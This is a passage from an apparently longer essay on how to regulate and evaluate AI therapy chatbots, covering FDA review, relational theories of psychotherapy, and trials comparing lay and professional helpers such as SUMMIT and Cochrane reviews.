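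Some products do pass FDA review. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, cites Motivista, a prescription product for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as lack of motivation, which the FDA cleared in July 2026. Motivista isn't a conversational AI, and Moen, whose company makes an app, found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026.

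### The November 2025 meeting

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should judge such products. The agency described a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. The patient would use it alone at home.

Committee members thought the chatbot could widen access and shorten waits, but they wanted better evidence than a comparison with a waiting list. That is sensible for anyone who cares about techniques, because warm attention alone might beat a waiting list. They also wanted trials to measure how well patients function in daily life and how often the chatbot misses a sign of danger. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that a clinician should first check for other causes, such as substance use or a metabolic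 condition, and agree with the patient on a plan in case symptoms get worse.

The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription. Members would consider this for people who already had a diagnosis, but only for mild depression. They worried more about a version that would diagnose and treat people by itself. The 26-year-old woman, who has symptoms but no diagnosis, is the kind of person who might buy it. Members said that AI systems could not yet reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. They saw the greatest risk in a product that would diagnose and treat several conditions, and said that products for children and adolescents would need to meet a much higher standard of evidence.

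Speakers disagreed about how to regulate a product that keeps changing. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, wanted experts to monitor the fidelity of a chatbot's conversations during trials, and she wanted separate trials for any new therapeutic strategy that emerged. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought constantly changing systems were nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an understaffed agency. Jacobson proposed that developers test their own models continually while the FDA audits how they do it. That is more practical than a new trial for every update, but it relies on companies to look hard for faults in their own products.

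Jacobson also warned against tying approval to a single diagnosis, since many patients have several problems at once. This complicates the technique view, because its lists match treatments to particular disorders. The man who panics on trains may also be depressed and drink too much, and a chatbot that can discuss only his panic would be of limited use to him. But each condition a developer adds gives the chatbot more ways to choose the wrong technique.

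The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials for each therapy chatbot, according to its newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. That requirement is close to the one Chambless's task force used.

### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has not settled on a policy. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices, and by November it had received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The agency says in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is not even draft guidance. The law firm Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

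The paper's main idea is modelled on how doctors are trained and licensed. As Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge and safety, then show what it can do in more realistic conditions, for instance with standardised patients, who are usually actors playing a scripted case. An actor could play the man on the train and plead to get off. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

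The FDA is already trying something similar on a small scale. Companies in its TEMPO pilot can offer devices without prior authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has admitted to the pilot Limbic, a London company whose AI voice agent provides CBT for anxiety or depression by telephone. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes 20-minute sessions for patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over, and a clinician remains responsible for each patient.

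The pilot should reveal common problems quickly. Some people with depression recover without CBT, so the pilot will be less informative about whether the CBT works unless Limbic also follows similar patients who don't receive it.

### Why Woebot closed

Woebot was close to what a technique standard would require, because its staff wrote its CBT-based replies in advance. It launched in 2017 and closed its consumer app on 30 June 2025. In 2021, the FDA gave a version for postpartum depression its Breakthrough Device designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The designation speeds up review of promising devices but doesn't authorise their sale as treatments.

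Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, a newsletter from the health news site STAT, reports that this was a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. Generative AI made it worse, because the FDA had given no guidance on how to test products built on language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid the FDA altogether.

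This is a founder's explanation of a failed product, and Woebot also faced free competition from ChatGPT. The FDA hadn't ordered the app to close, and the company had offered it for years without authorisation. But authorisation would probably have helped the company earn money. Bradley Karlin, of the federal research agency ARPA-H, told the November meeting that insurers tended to cover prescription products cleared by the FDA but did not yet cover standalone conversational ones. Woebot therefore had a strong reason to seek authorisation that a company selling a general assistant by subscription did not have.

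### Chatbots that make no medical claim

Device rules, like licensing laws, give developers a reason to relabel their products. According to Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), many developers already call their chatbots wellness or companionship products to avoid device rules.

At the November meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended the wellness category. His company's app, Ash, supports people with stress and relationship problems and repeatedly tells them that it can't diagnose them. He argued that existing FDA rules deal with the main risks of such products. Zuckerman answered this kind of argument by saying that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The young woman might open a wellness app to complain about her sleep and mention ten minutes later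 that nobody would miss her.

General-purpose chatbots are even further from the FDA's reach. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by saying it would not focus on them, and Covington points out that the 2026 paper doesn't settle which AI functions count as devices. Yet the man on the train can already ask ChatGPT to plan his exposure exercises. It may do this well, or reassure him so readily that he never boards the train. No one is required to run a trial to find out which, and without a manual, a fidelity rater would have nothing to check the conversation against.

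## The case for judging how the helper relates to the person

A rater with no manual could still judge how ChatGPT treats the man on the train, for instance by checking whether it asks what frightens him before giving advice. People who hold the third view think that behaviour like this accounts for much of any therapy's benefit, and that techniques depend on it.

### From Rosenzweig to Bordin

Rosenzweig (1936), in *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy*, observed that psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and others could all point to people they had cured, although their theories contradicted each other. He concluded that a cure doesn't prove the therapist's theory, because something the therapist hasn't noticed may be responsible. Psychoanalysis, for instance, might work because the analyst unwittingly lets the patient unlearn bad social habits, which would support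 Pavlov's theories better than Freud's.

He suggested that very different therapies might have some things in common. One was catharsis, the release of pent-up feeling. Another was the therapist's personality, which he admitted nobody could describe well. A third was a consistent set of ideas, which might help patients make sense of themselves even if the ideas were wrong.

Rosenzweig only assumed for the sake of argument that all therapies had comparable results, although Cuijpers and colleagues credit him with observing it. He called the assumption "not well-founded", since some treatments probably suited some patients better. His paper contains a hypothesis and no data, but the idea caught on quickly. Grencavage and Norcross (1990) describe a meeting in 1940 at which Rosenzweig, Carl Rogers and other therapists agreed that successful therapies shared several elements, including support,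 insight and a good relationship.

In *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change* (1957), Rogers listed six conditions and predicted that clients would improve if all six held for long enough, whatever the therapist's school. Therapist and client must be in psychological contact. The client must be in a state of "incongruence", roughly a mismatch between self-image and experience that leaves a person anxious or vulnerable. The therapist must be genuine, accept the client unconditionally and understand the client's view of things. The client must also perceive some of that acceptance and understanding. Rogers thought that therapists didn't need special professional knowledge and that techniques mattered mainly as ways of conveying these attitudes.

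In *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), the psychiatrist Jerome Frank compared psychotherapy with religious healing and placebos. Henderson, in *On Persuasion and Healing*, lists the four features that Frank thought all psychotherapies shared: an emotionally charged relationship, a healing setting, a "rationale or myth" that plausibly explains the symptoms, and a procedure for resolving them. According to *Demoralization and hope in clinical psychiatry and psychotherapy* (2011), Frank added in the second edition of his book that people mostly seek therapy because they are demoralised, meaning that they have failed to meet their own or others' expectations and feel powerless to do anything about it.

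Frank chose the word "myth" because therapists don't give up such explanations when a treatment fails, so nothing can disprove them. He also thought that a plausible interpretation could help even if it was incorrect. In the American Mental Health Foundation's *Psychotherapies, Part 2*, he cites a therapist who gave four patients the same six all-purpose interpretations, about a month apart. One was that the patient seemed to live as though constantly apologising. Anxiety fell after 20 of the 24 interpretations. With four patients and no comparison group, this shows little about why anxiety fell, since any attentive remark might have had the same effect. But it is a reason to be careful with language models, which can easily produce many plausible interpretations.

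In Frank's account, credentials may also be part of what helps, which licensing boards don't usually claim. He defined a therapist as a "trained socially-sanctioned healer" in the American Mental Health Foundation's *Psychotherapies, Part 1*. Seeing a licence on the wall might therefore help the young woman by giving her hope, even if the licence is weak evidence of the psychologist's skill.

*The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979) made the relationship easier to study by dividing it into agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond. Bordin thought the strength of this alliance mattered more than the type of therapy, but acknowledged that the idea was too new to have much direct evidence.

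Bordin also argued that different therapies need different alliances. A client who fills in a daily record of assertive behaviour, for example, needs a different kind of bond with the therapist than a client whose therapist discloses personal feelings. The alliance is strong when the demands of the therapy suit both client and therapist. This makes a helper's relational skill hard to certify, because a therapist or chatbot may form a strong alliance with one client and a weak one with the next.

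### Wampold's contextual model

The psychologist Bruce Wampold has combined these ideas in his contextual model. The blog post *Common Factors (Wampold)* (2018) reproduces long extracts from his 2015 paper on the model, along with an interview.

The model starts with an initial bond. When the young woman meets the psychologist, she quickly decides whether to trust her. Wampold cites evidence that people judge a face's trustworthiness within a tenth of a second, and he suspects that clothes, furniture and diplomas matter too. More clients quit after the first session than at any other point. If the woman stays, therapy can help her in three ways.

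The first is the real relationship, in which two people are genuine with each other and see each other as they are. A client can tell her psychologist that she thinks nobody would miss her, and the psychologist won't end the relationship. Wampold thinks this kind of contact is good for people in itself, especially if they are lonely.

The second is expectation. Clients usually arrive with their own explanation of the problem, and it often gives them no way to solve it. The woman may believe she is a dull person whom others tolerate. The psychologist might suggest instead that seeing less of her friends has removed most of what used to cheer her up, and that her low mood makes her withdraw further. If she accepts this, she has a reason to think she can do something about her mood.

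The third consists of healthy actions. She might get up at the same time every day and ring one friend a week. Advocates of specific techniques think such tasks work by correcting whatever keeps her depressed. Wampold thinks many different tasks would work, provided they are good for her and she believes in them enough to carry them out. He would expect similar results from interpersonal therapy that got her to repair a friendship and cognitive therapy that got her to question the thought that nobody would miss her.

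Helpers still need technique. In the interview, Wampold discusses trials that compare structured treatments with supportive therapy, in which an empathic therapist offers no explanation or plan. He says supportive therapy is much better than nothing but works less well than structured treatments on the problems those treatments target. He thinks some humanistic therapists provide too little structure, and that CBT without warmth is also much less effective.

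McAleavey and Castonguay add that common and specific factors can work against each other as well as together. For instance, comfort that strengthens a helper's bond with the man on the train may spoil the exposure. A relational standard based on Wampold's model would therefore have to cover not only warmth but also whether the helper offered a coherent explanation, whether the client accepted it, and whether the two agreed on something worth doing.

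### Judging chatbots by their behaviour

One conclusion for AI is that standards should measure how the helper relates to the person, using the same measures for psychologists, volunteers and chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, Giotakos (2025) expects AI therapy to become more effective as developers build more of the common factors into it.

The best argument for judging how the helper relates to the person is that clients know a therapist only through what the therapist says and does. If a therapist is thinking about lunch but responds exactly as an attentive one would, it is hard to see how the lapse could slow the client's recovery. Whatever helps in the relationship has to reach the client through the therapist's behaviour, which raters can observe.

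Chatbots can do well on this measure. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, a panel read replies to therapy scenarios and could barely tell which ones ChatGPT had written and which came from expert therapists. The panel also rated ChatGPT's replies much higher on common factors (*d* = 1.63). But the panel judged only written replies to scenarios, so the study doesn't show that clients would recover or that ratings like these predict improvement.

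What clients believe about the helper may also matter. Henderson guesses that Frank would have said users of internet treatments with no therapist present must think "some clever person is behind it". If so, a sentence that comforts someone who thinks a person wrote it might do nothing for someone who knows that a program did. But knowing that they are talking to a program could also help some people. *The algorithmic patient* mentions that some users disclose sensitive things more readily to a machine, because it won't judge them. Supporters of behavioural standards can account for both effects only if they test chatbots on people who know they are talking to one.

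### The argument that software cannot offer a relationship

Many therapists accept that the relationship is central but conclude that software shouldn't act as a therapist because, in their view, it can't have one. The National Counselling & Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), which represents over 18,500 practitioners in the UK, takes this position. Moss (2025), in *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools safe for users*, writes on its behalf that AI lacks the trust, reciprocity and attunement that effective therapy depends on. BACP's *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026), from another British professional body, welcomes AI's potential to widen access but says it cannot replace the relationship.

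The society set out six rules in NCPS's *Principles for Relational Safeguards in AI Mental Health Tools*:

- Time-bound: sessions should open and close clearly, so that users have time to practise skills on their own.
- Supportive: a tool may help with journalling or finding words for a feeling, but may not create treatment plans.
- Adjunctive: it should add to therapy, and never override the therapist's judgement.
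- Transparent: it should tell users that it isn't a therapeutic relationship and disclose the approach behind its design.
- User-autonomous: users should control its features and their data.
- Safeguarded: it should direct users at risk to human help and, where possible, bring in a live service.

Several of these rules would make sense even if software could have relationships. The ban on treatment plans and the requirement that AI accompany therapy are harder to defend for people who have no therapist. During her five-week wait, the young woman could use a tool that followed these rules to describe her bad nights, but not to plan what to do about them. According to Wampold, supportive therapy lacks an explanation and a plan. Moss herself cites NHS data suggesting that 16,522 people have waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment.

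The NCPS makes its best argument in *New Ipsos research shows why so many Britons are turning to AI*, which holds that the experience "cannot be simulated" because therapist and client create it together. Caring words are only a small part of it. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy similarly argues that a model has "nothing at stake in what happens next", even with a complete record of what a patient has said.

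Having something at stake could matter a great deal to clients who expect others to reject them. They may test the therapist or try to please, as they do in other relationships. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* explains that the therapist can then respond in a way the client doesn't expect, which gives the client a new experience of a relationship.

A chatbot's warmth might not have the same effect. Suppose the young woman is 80% sure that people would pull away if they really knew her. If she is right, someone who hears the worst about her might still respond warmly 30% of the time, and if she is wrong, 90% of the time. After one warm response, she should be only 57% sure. A chatbot that is warm to everyone would respond warmly in either case, so she would learn nothing about other people and should stay 80% sure, though she might feel better that evening.

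This is a good argument, but it applies to people as well as chatbots. Psychologists are paid to be warm, so the volunteer's kindness may teach her more than the psychologist's. The argument also applies to only some of what people learn in therapy. The man on the train needs to find out whether a pounding heart will make him collapse, and he can learn that from the ride no matter who suggested it.

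### Where the two sides part

Both sides think the relationship matters. They disagree about whether it helps because of what the helper does and the client perceives, or because the helper is a person who could be hurt, get bored or leave.

The classic accounts don't settle whether help depends on what the therapist feels or what the client perceives, because they require both. Rogers wanted the therapist to feel acceptance and the client to perceive it. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes a formula from Wampold and his co-author Zac Imel that requires a therapist who believes in the treatment and a client who believes that the therapist understands. With human therapists, the feeling and the perception usually occur together, so researchers had little reason to separate them. But a client may perceive acceptance from a chatbot even though, as far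 as anyone knows, the chatbot feels none.

Researchers could test part of the disagreement by giving people identical replies and telling some that a person wrote them and others that a program did, but this would deceive one group. Comparing an openly artificial helper with a human one over several months would avoid the deception. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* leaves open whether clients can form a strong enough alliance with something they know is an algorithm, and suggests that the answer may depend on the problem being treated.

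Software might still be able to treat people even if the counselling bodies are right that it can't have a real relationship with them. In Wampold's model, the real relationship is one of three ways therapy helps. The other two need the client to trust the therapist enough to accept an explanation and act on it. The case for barring AI from therapy therefore also depends on showing that people can't trust a program in this way, or that they are harmed when they do.

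Trials can't settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about what people value. *The algorithmic patient* warns against a "Turing Trap", the temptation to judge AI therapy by whether it can mimic the outputs of human therapy, such as fewer symptoms. Someone who wants another person to know and care about her misses something with a chatbot, even if her PHQ-9 depression score falls. That is a good reason to tell her plainly that she is talking to a chatbot, but not to withhold one that would lower her score when she has nobody else.

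### Is the idea too loose to test?

Critics of the common factors approach complain that the term can mean almost anything. *Measuring Verbal Psychotherapeutic Techniques* describes a project that listed the 22 common factors that at least two authors had proposed. One of them is cognitive restructuring, the central technique of cognitive therapy. Giotakos reproduces a list that contains both "desensitization" and "placebo effect". With lists this broad, any therapy that works will contain some common factors, so its success can't count for or against the theory.

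The contextual model has a similar weakness. If exposure cures the man's panic, Wampold can classify riding the train as a healthy action. If exposure beats another treatment, he can say the other treatment never gave clients a believable explanation.

The complaint is fair about the category as a whole, but researchers can test each factor in it separately. Cuijpers and colleagues listed what researchers need to show that a factor causes recovery. The factor should change before the symptoms do, and more of it should bring more improvement. Researchers also need to rule out other causes, support the link with experiments, and have a strong theory of how the factor works. In 2019, Cuijpers and colleagues found no factor, common or specific, that met all these requirements, so the technique view was also unproven.

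Wampold's model also makes testable predictions. Therapists who deliver the same treatment should get different results, and treatments should work better when their explanations fit clients' culture. Treatments that clients find equally believable should do about equally well. To test this last prediction fairly, researchers would have to ask clients how believable they find each treatment before anyone knows which one did better.

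Rogers's version would be the easiest to disprove. If therapists need no special professional knowledge, lay helpers who are genuine, accepting and understanding should do about as well as licensed therapists.

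## Do licensed helpers get better results than lay helpers?

Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley came close to testing Rogers's prediction in a trial they published in 1979. They compared experienced psychotherapists with college professors who had no training in therapy but were chosen for their ability to form understanding relationships. Each group treated about 15 students, most of them depressed or anxious, in a limited number of sessions. On average, the professors' clients improved as much as the therapists' clients, although Strupp and Hadley had expected the therapists' technical skills to give them an advantage.

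The trial became famous, but it had only 15 clients in each group, so the 95% confidence interval around the difference between them extends about 0.7 standard deviations either way. If the therapists had been better by half a standard deviation, the trial would probably have missed it. Stein and Lambert (1984) later converted the results into effect sizes and put the therapists ahead by about 0.2 on independent clinicians' ratings. Strupp revisited the trial years later to correct what he saw as misunderstandings of it.

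Researchers rarely recorded who held a licence. They usually compared "professionals", meaning people with a graduate degree in a mental health field, with people without one.

### Arguing over the same studies

Also in 1979, the psychologist Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 studies that compared professionals with paraprofessionals, many of whom were college students or other lay helpers. He concluded that the paraprofessionals' clients did at least as well, regardless of the studies' quality. But most of the studies seem to have been poor, since Stein and Lambert report that two critics went through Durlak's list and rejected nearly all of it.

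Reviewers at the time often counted how many studies found a significant difference and treated the rest as ties, which makes ties look more common than they are. If professionals really were better by *d* = 0.3, and 20 research teams each tested this with 20 clients per group, only about three teams would find a significant difference. A reviewer would count the other 17 studies as ties.

John Hattie and two colleagues avoided this problem in 1984 by calculating effect sizes from most of Durlak's studies. They concluded that paraprofessionals' clients improved more than professionals' clients. Berman and Norton (1985), in *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?*, objected that Hattie's team had used unsuitable studies and invalid statistics.

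Hattie's team had drawn 154 comparisons from 39 studies, or about four from each. If a study gives 40 clients four questionnaires that measure much the same thing, treating the results as four separate studies counts those 40 clients as 160. The confidence interval is then half as wide as it should be, so chance differences can look real.

When Berman and Norton left out the problematic studies and reorganised the data, the paraprofessionals' advantage disappeared and the two groups were about equally effective overall. Professionals may have done slightly better in brief treatments and with older patients. *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy* came to a similar view in 1994 and suggested that researchers stop comparing professional therapies with each other and test them against help from non-professionals.

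Faust and Zlotnick (1995), in *Another dodo bird verdict?*, examined the main criticisms of studies comparing professional and lay helpers and found no sign that weak methods had systematically biased the results against professionals. But weak methods can also hide a difference without favouring either side. If the questionnaires are unreliable, or helpers in both groups do whatever they like, the measured gap between the groups tends to be smaller than the real one.

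Stein and Lambert's 1984 meta-analysis suggests how little these studies could reveal. They calculated 46 effect sizes comparing more and less experienced therapists, including trainees and paraprofessionals, and the average was zero. But about half of the 46 were exactly zero, which is unlikely to happen by measurement alone. Many probably came from researchers reporting only that a difference wasn't significant. Almost none of the studies included an untreated group, so a tie could mean that both groups of therapists helped or that neither did. Stein and Lambert therefore called the zeros inconclusive.

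They also noticed that researchers who favoured non-traditional helpers tended to find that such helpers did as well as others. Bias could explain this, or these researchers may have trained and supported their lay helpers better.

Stein and Lambert updated their 1984 analysis in *Graduate Training in Psychotherapy* (1995), relying on studies that compared therapists with different amounts of training or experience under the same conditions. They found modest advantages for better-trained therapists, whose clients dropped out less and improved more. Most therapists gain training, experience and age together, so it is hard to say which of these helped.

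### What 106 clients can show

In 2005, Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *The involvement of paraprofessionals for anxiety and depressive disorders*. The review used stricter criteria, accepting only randomised trials that measured symptoms. Decades of research had produced only five such trials comparing paraprofessionals with professionals, with 106 clients in total. The pooled difference was close to zero (*d* = 0.09).

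The problem is the uncertainty around that figure. With *N* clients split evenly between two groups, the standard error of *d* is about √(4/*N*), so the 95% interval extends either way by

1.96 × √(4/106) ≈ 0.38.

The reviewers' own interval is a little narrower, from −0.23 to 0.40. Their summary gives 128 clients for what appears to be a subset of these studies, so at least one of the counts is probably wrong. The data are still consistent with a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be 2.4 points on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire if its standard deviation is 6.

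If professionals really were better by 0.3, a comparison of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time. The reviewers therefore said they couldn't conclude how paraprofessionals compare with professionals. They were more confident that paraprofessionals are better than no treatment. In three studies of women, all with volunteer helpers, the pooled odds ratio for still being unwell at the end was 0.30. If 60% of untreated women were still unwell, about 31% of the women who saw a volunteer would be.

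A trial would need about 384 clients to narrow the interval to ±0.2. Nobody ran one that large on this question for another 15 years.

### The SUMMIT trial

SUMMIT is the best comparison so far. Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*, recruited 1,230 people in Toronto, North Carolina and the Chicago area, almost all of them women, who were pregnant or had recently given birth and had symptoms of depression. They assigned them at random to four groups:

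- 472 saw a non-specialist by video.
- 145 saw a non-specialist in person.
- 469 saw a specialist by video.
- 144 saw a specialist in person.

The in-person groups are smaller because the pandemic repeatedly halted face-to-face sessions.

Everyone was offered the same treatment, six to eight weekly sessions of behavioural activation. The helper and client work out which activities the client enjoys or values, and the helper plans more of them into her week and looks for ways she avoids things. This resembles the plan Wampold's model might produce for the young woman.

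The specialists were psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers with at least five years' experience of giving therapy. The non-specialists were nurses, midwives and doulas (who support women through pregnancy and birth), none of whom had formal mental health training or had delivered psychotherapy before. But nurses and midwives hold professional licences that they could lose for misconduct, so SUMMIT didn't test what happens when helpers are accountable to no one.

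*Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)* (Singla, Meltzer-Brody and colleagues, 2021), the trial's protocol, describes how the researchers chose and prepared specialists and non-specialists. They had each non-specialist applicant talk to a mock patient during the job interview and rated how well it went. They chose specialists mainly by location, availability and good standing with their professional bodies. Non-specialists then had four days of training, and specialists had three. Before joining the trial, both groups had to pass a multiple-choice exam and a role-play with an actor, treat one or two practice clients over eight weeks, and show that they were competent.

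After that, the non-specialists got much more support. They met regularly with an expert clinician (weekly, according to the protocol) and once a month rated a recorded session with the expert. The specialists met among themselves and could call the expert when they wanted to.

Three months after joining, the women assigned to non-specialists averaged 9.27 on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 30. Those assigned to specialists averaged 8.91. Both groups had started at nearly 16. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 10%, or 0.89 points. They reported an upper limit of 0.86 for the difference, so the non-specialists met the criterion for non-inferiority.

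They only just passed, and the criterion was lenient in one respect. The intervals around the two averages imply that 0.86 is the limit of a one-sided 95% interval, which is the same as the top of an ordinary 90% interval. The ordinary 95% interval would reach about

0.36 + √(0.425² + 0.42²) ≈ 0.96,

which is just outside the margin. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the women, such as their initial symptoms, the equivalent limit was about 0.85, just inside it.

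This matters little in practice. A deficit of 0.96 points is about 0.19 standard deviations, half the deficit that the Cochrane data could not rule out. It is also less than 1.4 points, the lowest estimate Singla and colleagues cite for a difference that patients would care about. A large advantage for specialists in this kind of work now seems unlikely.

The specialists also didn't do clearly better with the women who had the most severe symptoms. These women's average scores fell from about 22 to 11.5 with non-specialists and to 11.0 with specialists, a difference that wasn't significant. Clients rated their alliance with the two kinds of helper almost identically, at 4.20 out of 5 for non-specialists and 4.12 for specialists. They were about equally satisfied too, even though 61% had said at the start that they would prefer a specialist and only 2% a non-specialist.

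Among women assigned to in-person treatment, 27% of those assigned to a non-specialist never attended a session, compared with 12.5% of those assigned to a specialist. Among women treated by video, about one in twenty in each group never attended. The pandemic may have contributed to the in-person gap, since the in-person groups were repeatedly interrupted. Some women may also have thought a non-specialist wasn't worth the journey.

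SUMMIT had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from treatment. Some women would have recovered anyway. The researchers defend this choice by saying that earlier trials had already shown that behavioural activation works, and that withholding it would arguably have been unethical. But the two groups of helpers would also have had similar results if neither had made any difference.

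### Peers and lay counsellors in poorer countries

Most research on lay helpers comes from countries where hardly anyone can see a specialist. *Technology-assisted cognitive-behavioral therapy for perinatal depression delivered by lived-experience peers* (Rahman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of delivering the Thinking Healthy Programme, an eight-session treatment based on CBT, in rural Pakistan. The trial randomised 70 village clusters with 980 depressed pregnant women.

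In half of the clusters, community health workers delivered the programme from a manual. In the other half, local mothers with no healthcare experience, whom the researchers call peers, delivered it with an app on a tablet. The app taught most of the CBT through stories about animated characters with problems like the client's. The peer paused the story to discuss how it applied to the client's life. The app let the peer concentrate on listening and support, and 18 hours of training were enough.

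Three months after giving birth, 92.3% of the women who saw peers no longer met the criteria for depression, compared with 83.5% of those who saw health workers. The researchers would have accepted a result up to 10 percentage points worse for peers, but even the lower confidence limit for the difference favoured peers by 4.25 points. By six months the rates were 92.0% and 89.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

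Neither group contained specialists, so the trial doesn't show how peers compare with psychologists. It also changed both the helpers and the delivery method, so the peers may have done well because they were mothers from the same villages, because they had fewer other duties than the health workers, or because the app delivered the CBT consistently.

Waqas, Seward and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing standard and technology-assisted peer-delivered CBT for perinatal depression*, found that greater support from family and friends accounted for a difference of 0.07 points on the PHQ-9 at six months, which is too small for anyone to notice. They found no such effect for the helpers' empathy or for CBT skills. Empathy may still have helped, since it couldn't explain a difference between the two kinds of helper if both were equally empathetic.

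*Transdiagnostic Psychological Interventions for Symptoms of Common Mental Disorders* (Ó hAnrachtaigh, Brown and colleagues, 2024) pooled 21 trials from poorer countries, with 5,843 participants. Non-specialists with an average of nine days' training reduced depression by 0.59 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.61, compared with control groups. After three to six months, the effect on depression had shrunk to 0.38.

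The control groups received enhanced usual care in 15 of the trials and were on a waiting list in five. Only one trial used an active comparison. So the pooled effect is good evidence that people do better with trained lay helpers than with what they would otherwise get, but it can't show whether they would have done better still with a psychologist. The effect may also be somewhat inflated, since just over half of the trials had a high risk of bias.

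A health ministry with almost no psychologists needs to know only whether lay helpers get better results than usual care. A Californian legislator has a harder choice, because a rule that allows lay helpers might draw some clients away from licensed ones.

### Where professionals did better

The clearest exception is young people with internalising problems (distress turned inwards, such as anxiety, depression and extreme shyness). *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents* (Weisz, Weiss and colleagues, 1987) pooled 108 studies and found that professionals were especially effective with these problems. They were no more effective than other helpers at treating aggression and impulsive behaviour.

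Weisz, Weiss and colleagues repeated the analysis with 150 studies in *Effects of Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents Revisited* (1995). This time paraprofessionals had larger effects than professionals overall, but professionals again did better with anxiety and depression.

One plausible explanation is that many of the paraprofessionals in these studies were parents and teachers, who can reward good behaviour all day. A psychologist who sees an aggressive child for an hour a week can't do that. A frightened or depressed child may need someone who can work out what the child is thinking, and may not want to talk to a parent about problems that involve that parent.

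However, Weisz and colleagues mostly compared professionals in some studies with paraprofessionals in others, so the severity of the children's problems and the treatments they received may both have differed. If professionals tended to treat anxious children with exposure and paraprofessionals offered them general support, the treatment could explain the difference in results.

A more direct comparison gives the professionals some support. *Quality improvement, implementation, and dissemination strategies to improve mental health care*, a review of services for children and adolescents, describes a trial in which school counsellors or psychologists treated social anxiety. The two groups followed the treatment about equally well, and most outcomes didn't differ. But the counsellors' group did less well on three measures, including remission, in tests for non-inferiority. The reviewers considered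 the evidence insufficient because of the study's limitations. School counsellors aren't lay helpers, so any real gap would be between two kinds of professional.

Adults with more serious problems may also do better with experienced therapists. Stein and Lambert saw signs of this in their 1984 review, but few of the clients in it were seriously ill, and 40% of the studies took place in college counselling centres.

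### Does experience help?

A licence usually requires hundreds or thousands of hours of supervised practice, so its value depends partly on whether experience makes therapists more effective. Early reviewers disagreed. In 1971 Allen Bergin found clear benefits in 53% of studies with experienced therapists and only 18% of those with inexperienced ones. A few years later, Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass found a correlation of zero between therapists' years of experience and outcomes across hundreds of studies.

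Both compared therapists across different studies, with different clients and settings. The range of experience was also narrow, because many therapists in trials were near the start of their careers. Even in the studies that Stein and Lambert chose for comparing experience directly, the experienced group typically had only six or seven years of training and practice combined, compared with 1.4 years for the inexperienced group. We can't tell from this what a therapist gains between the tenth year and the thirtieth.

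More recent studies don't suggest that more experienced therapists have much of an advantage. *Differences among trainees in client outcomes associated with the phase model* covers 1,318 clients of 64 therapists at a university counselling centre. Symptoms fell more among clients of interns and postdoctoral trainees than among clients of fully qualified psychologists. The centre may have given the psychologists its hardest cases, so this doesn't show that qualifying makes therapists worse. But if experience made a large difference, it would probably still be visible.

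It is better to follow the same therapists over time, as *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience* did. On average, the therapists' results got very slightly worse as they gained experience, though some therapists improved. The one consistent gain was that fewer of their clients quit early.

Stein and Lambert also found fewer early dropouts in their 1995 analysis. They had described a similar result in 1984, from a study of more than 13,000 clients at 17 American community mental health centres. Clients there were less likely to return after their first session if they had seen a paraprofessional. College counselling centres showed no such pattern.

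Dropout can hide an advantage in studies that analyse only the people who finish treatment. Suppose clients who finish improve by 6 points and those who quit improve by 1, whoever treats them. If 30% of lay helpers' clients quit and 20% of psychologists' clients do, the average improvement among everyone who started is 4.5 points for lay helpers and 5 for psychologists. A researcher who looked only at those who finished would find 6 points in both groups and report no difference.

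Therapists may learn so little from experience because they rarely find out whether they helped. Clients who quit don't usually explain why, and those who recover might have recovered anyway. If so, a therapist could learn more from a thousand hours of practice with good feedback than from ten thousand without it, and the supervision that lay helpers receive in trials may help them more than it seems to.

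### What the lay helpers had instead of a degree

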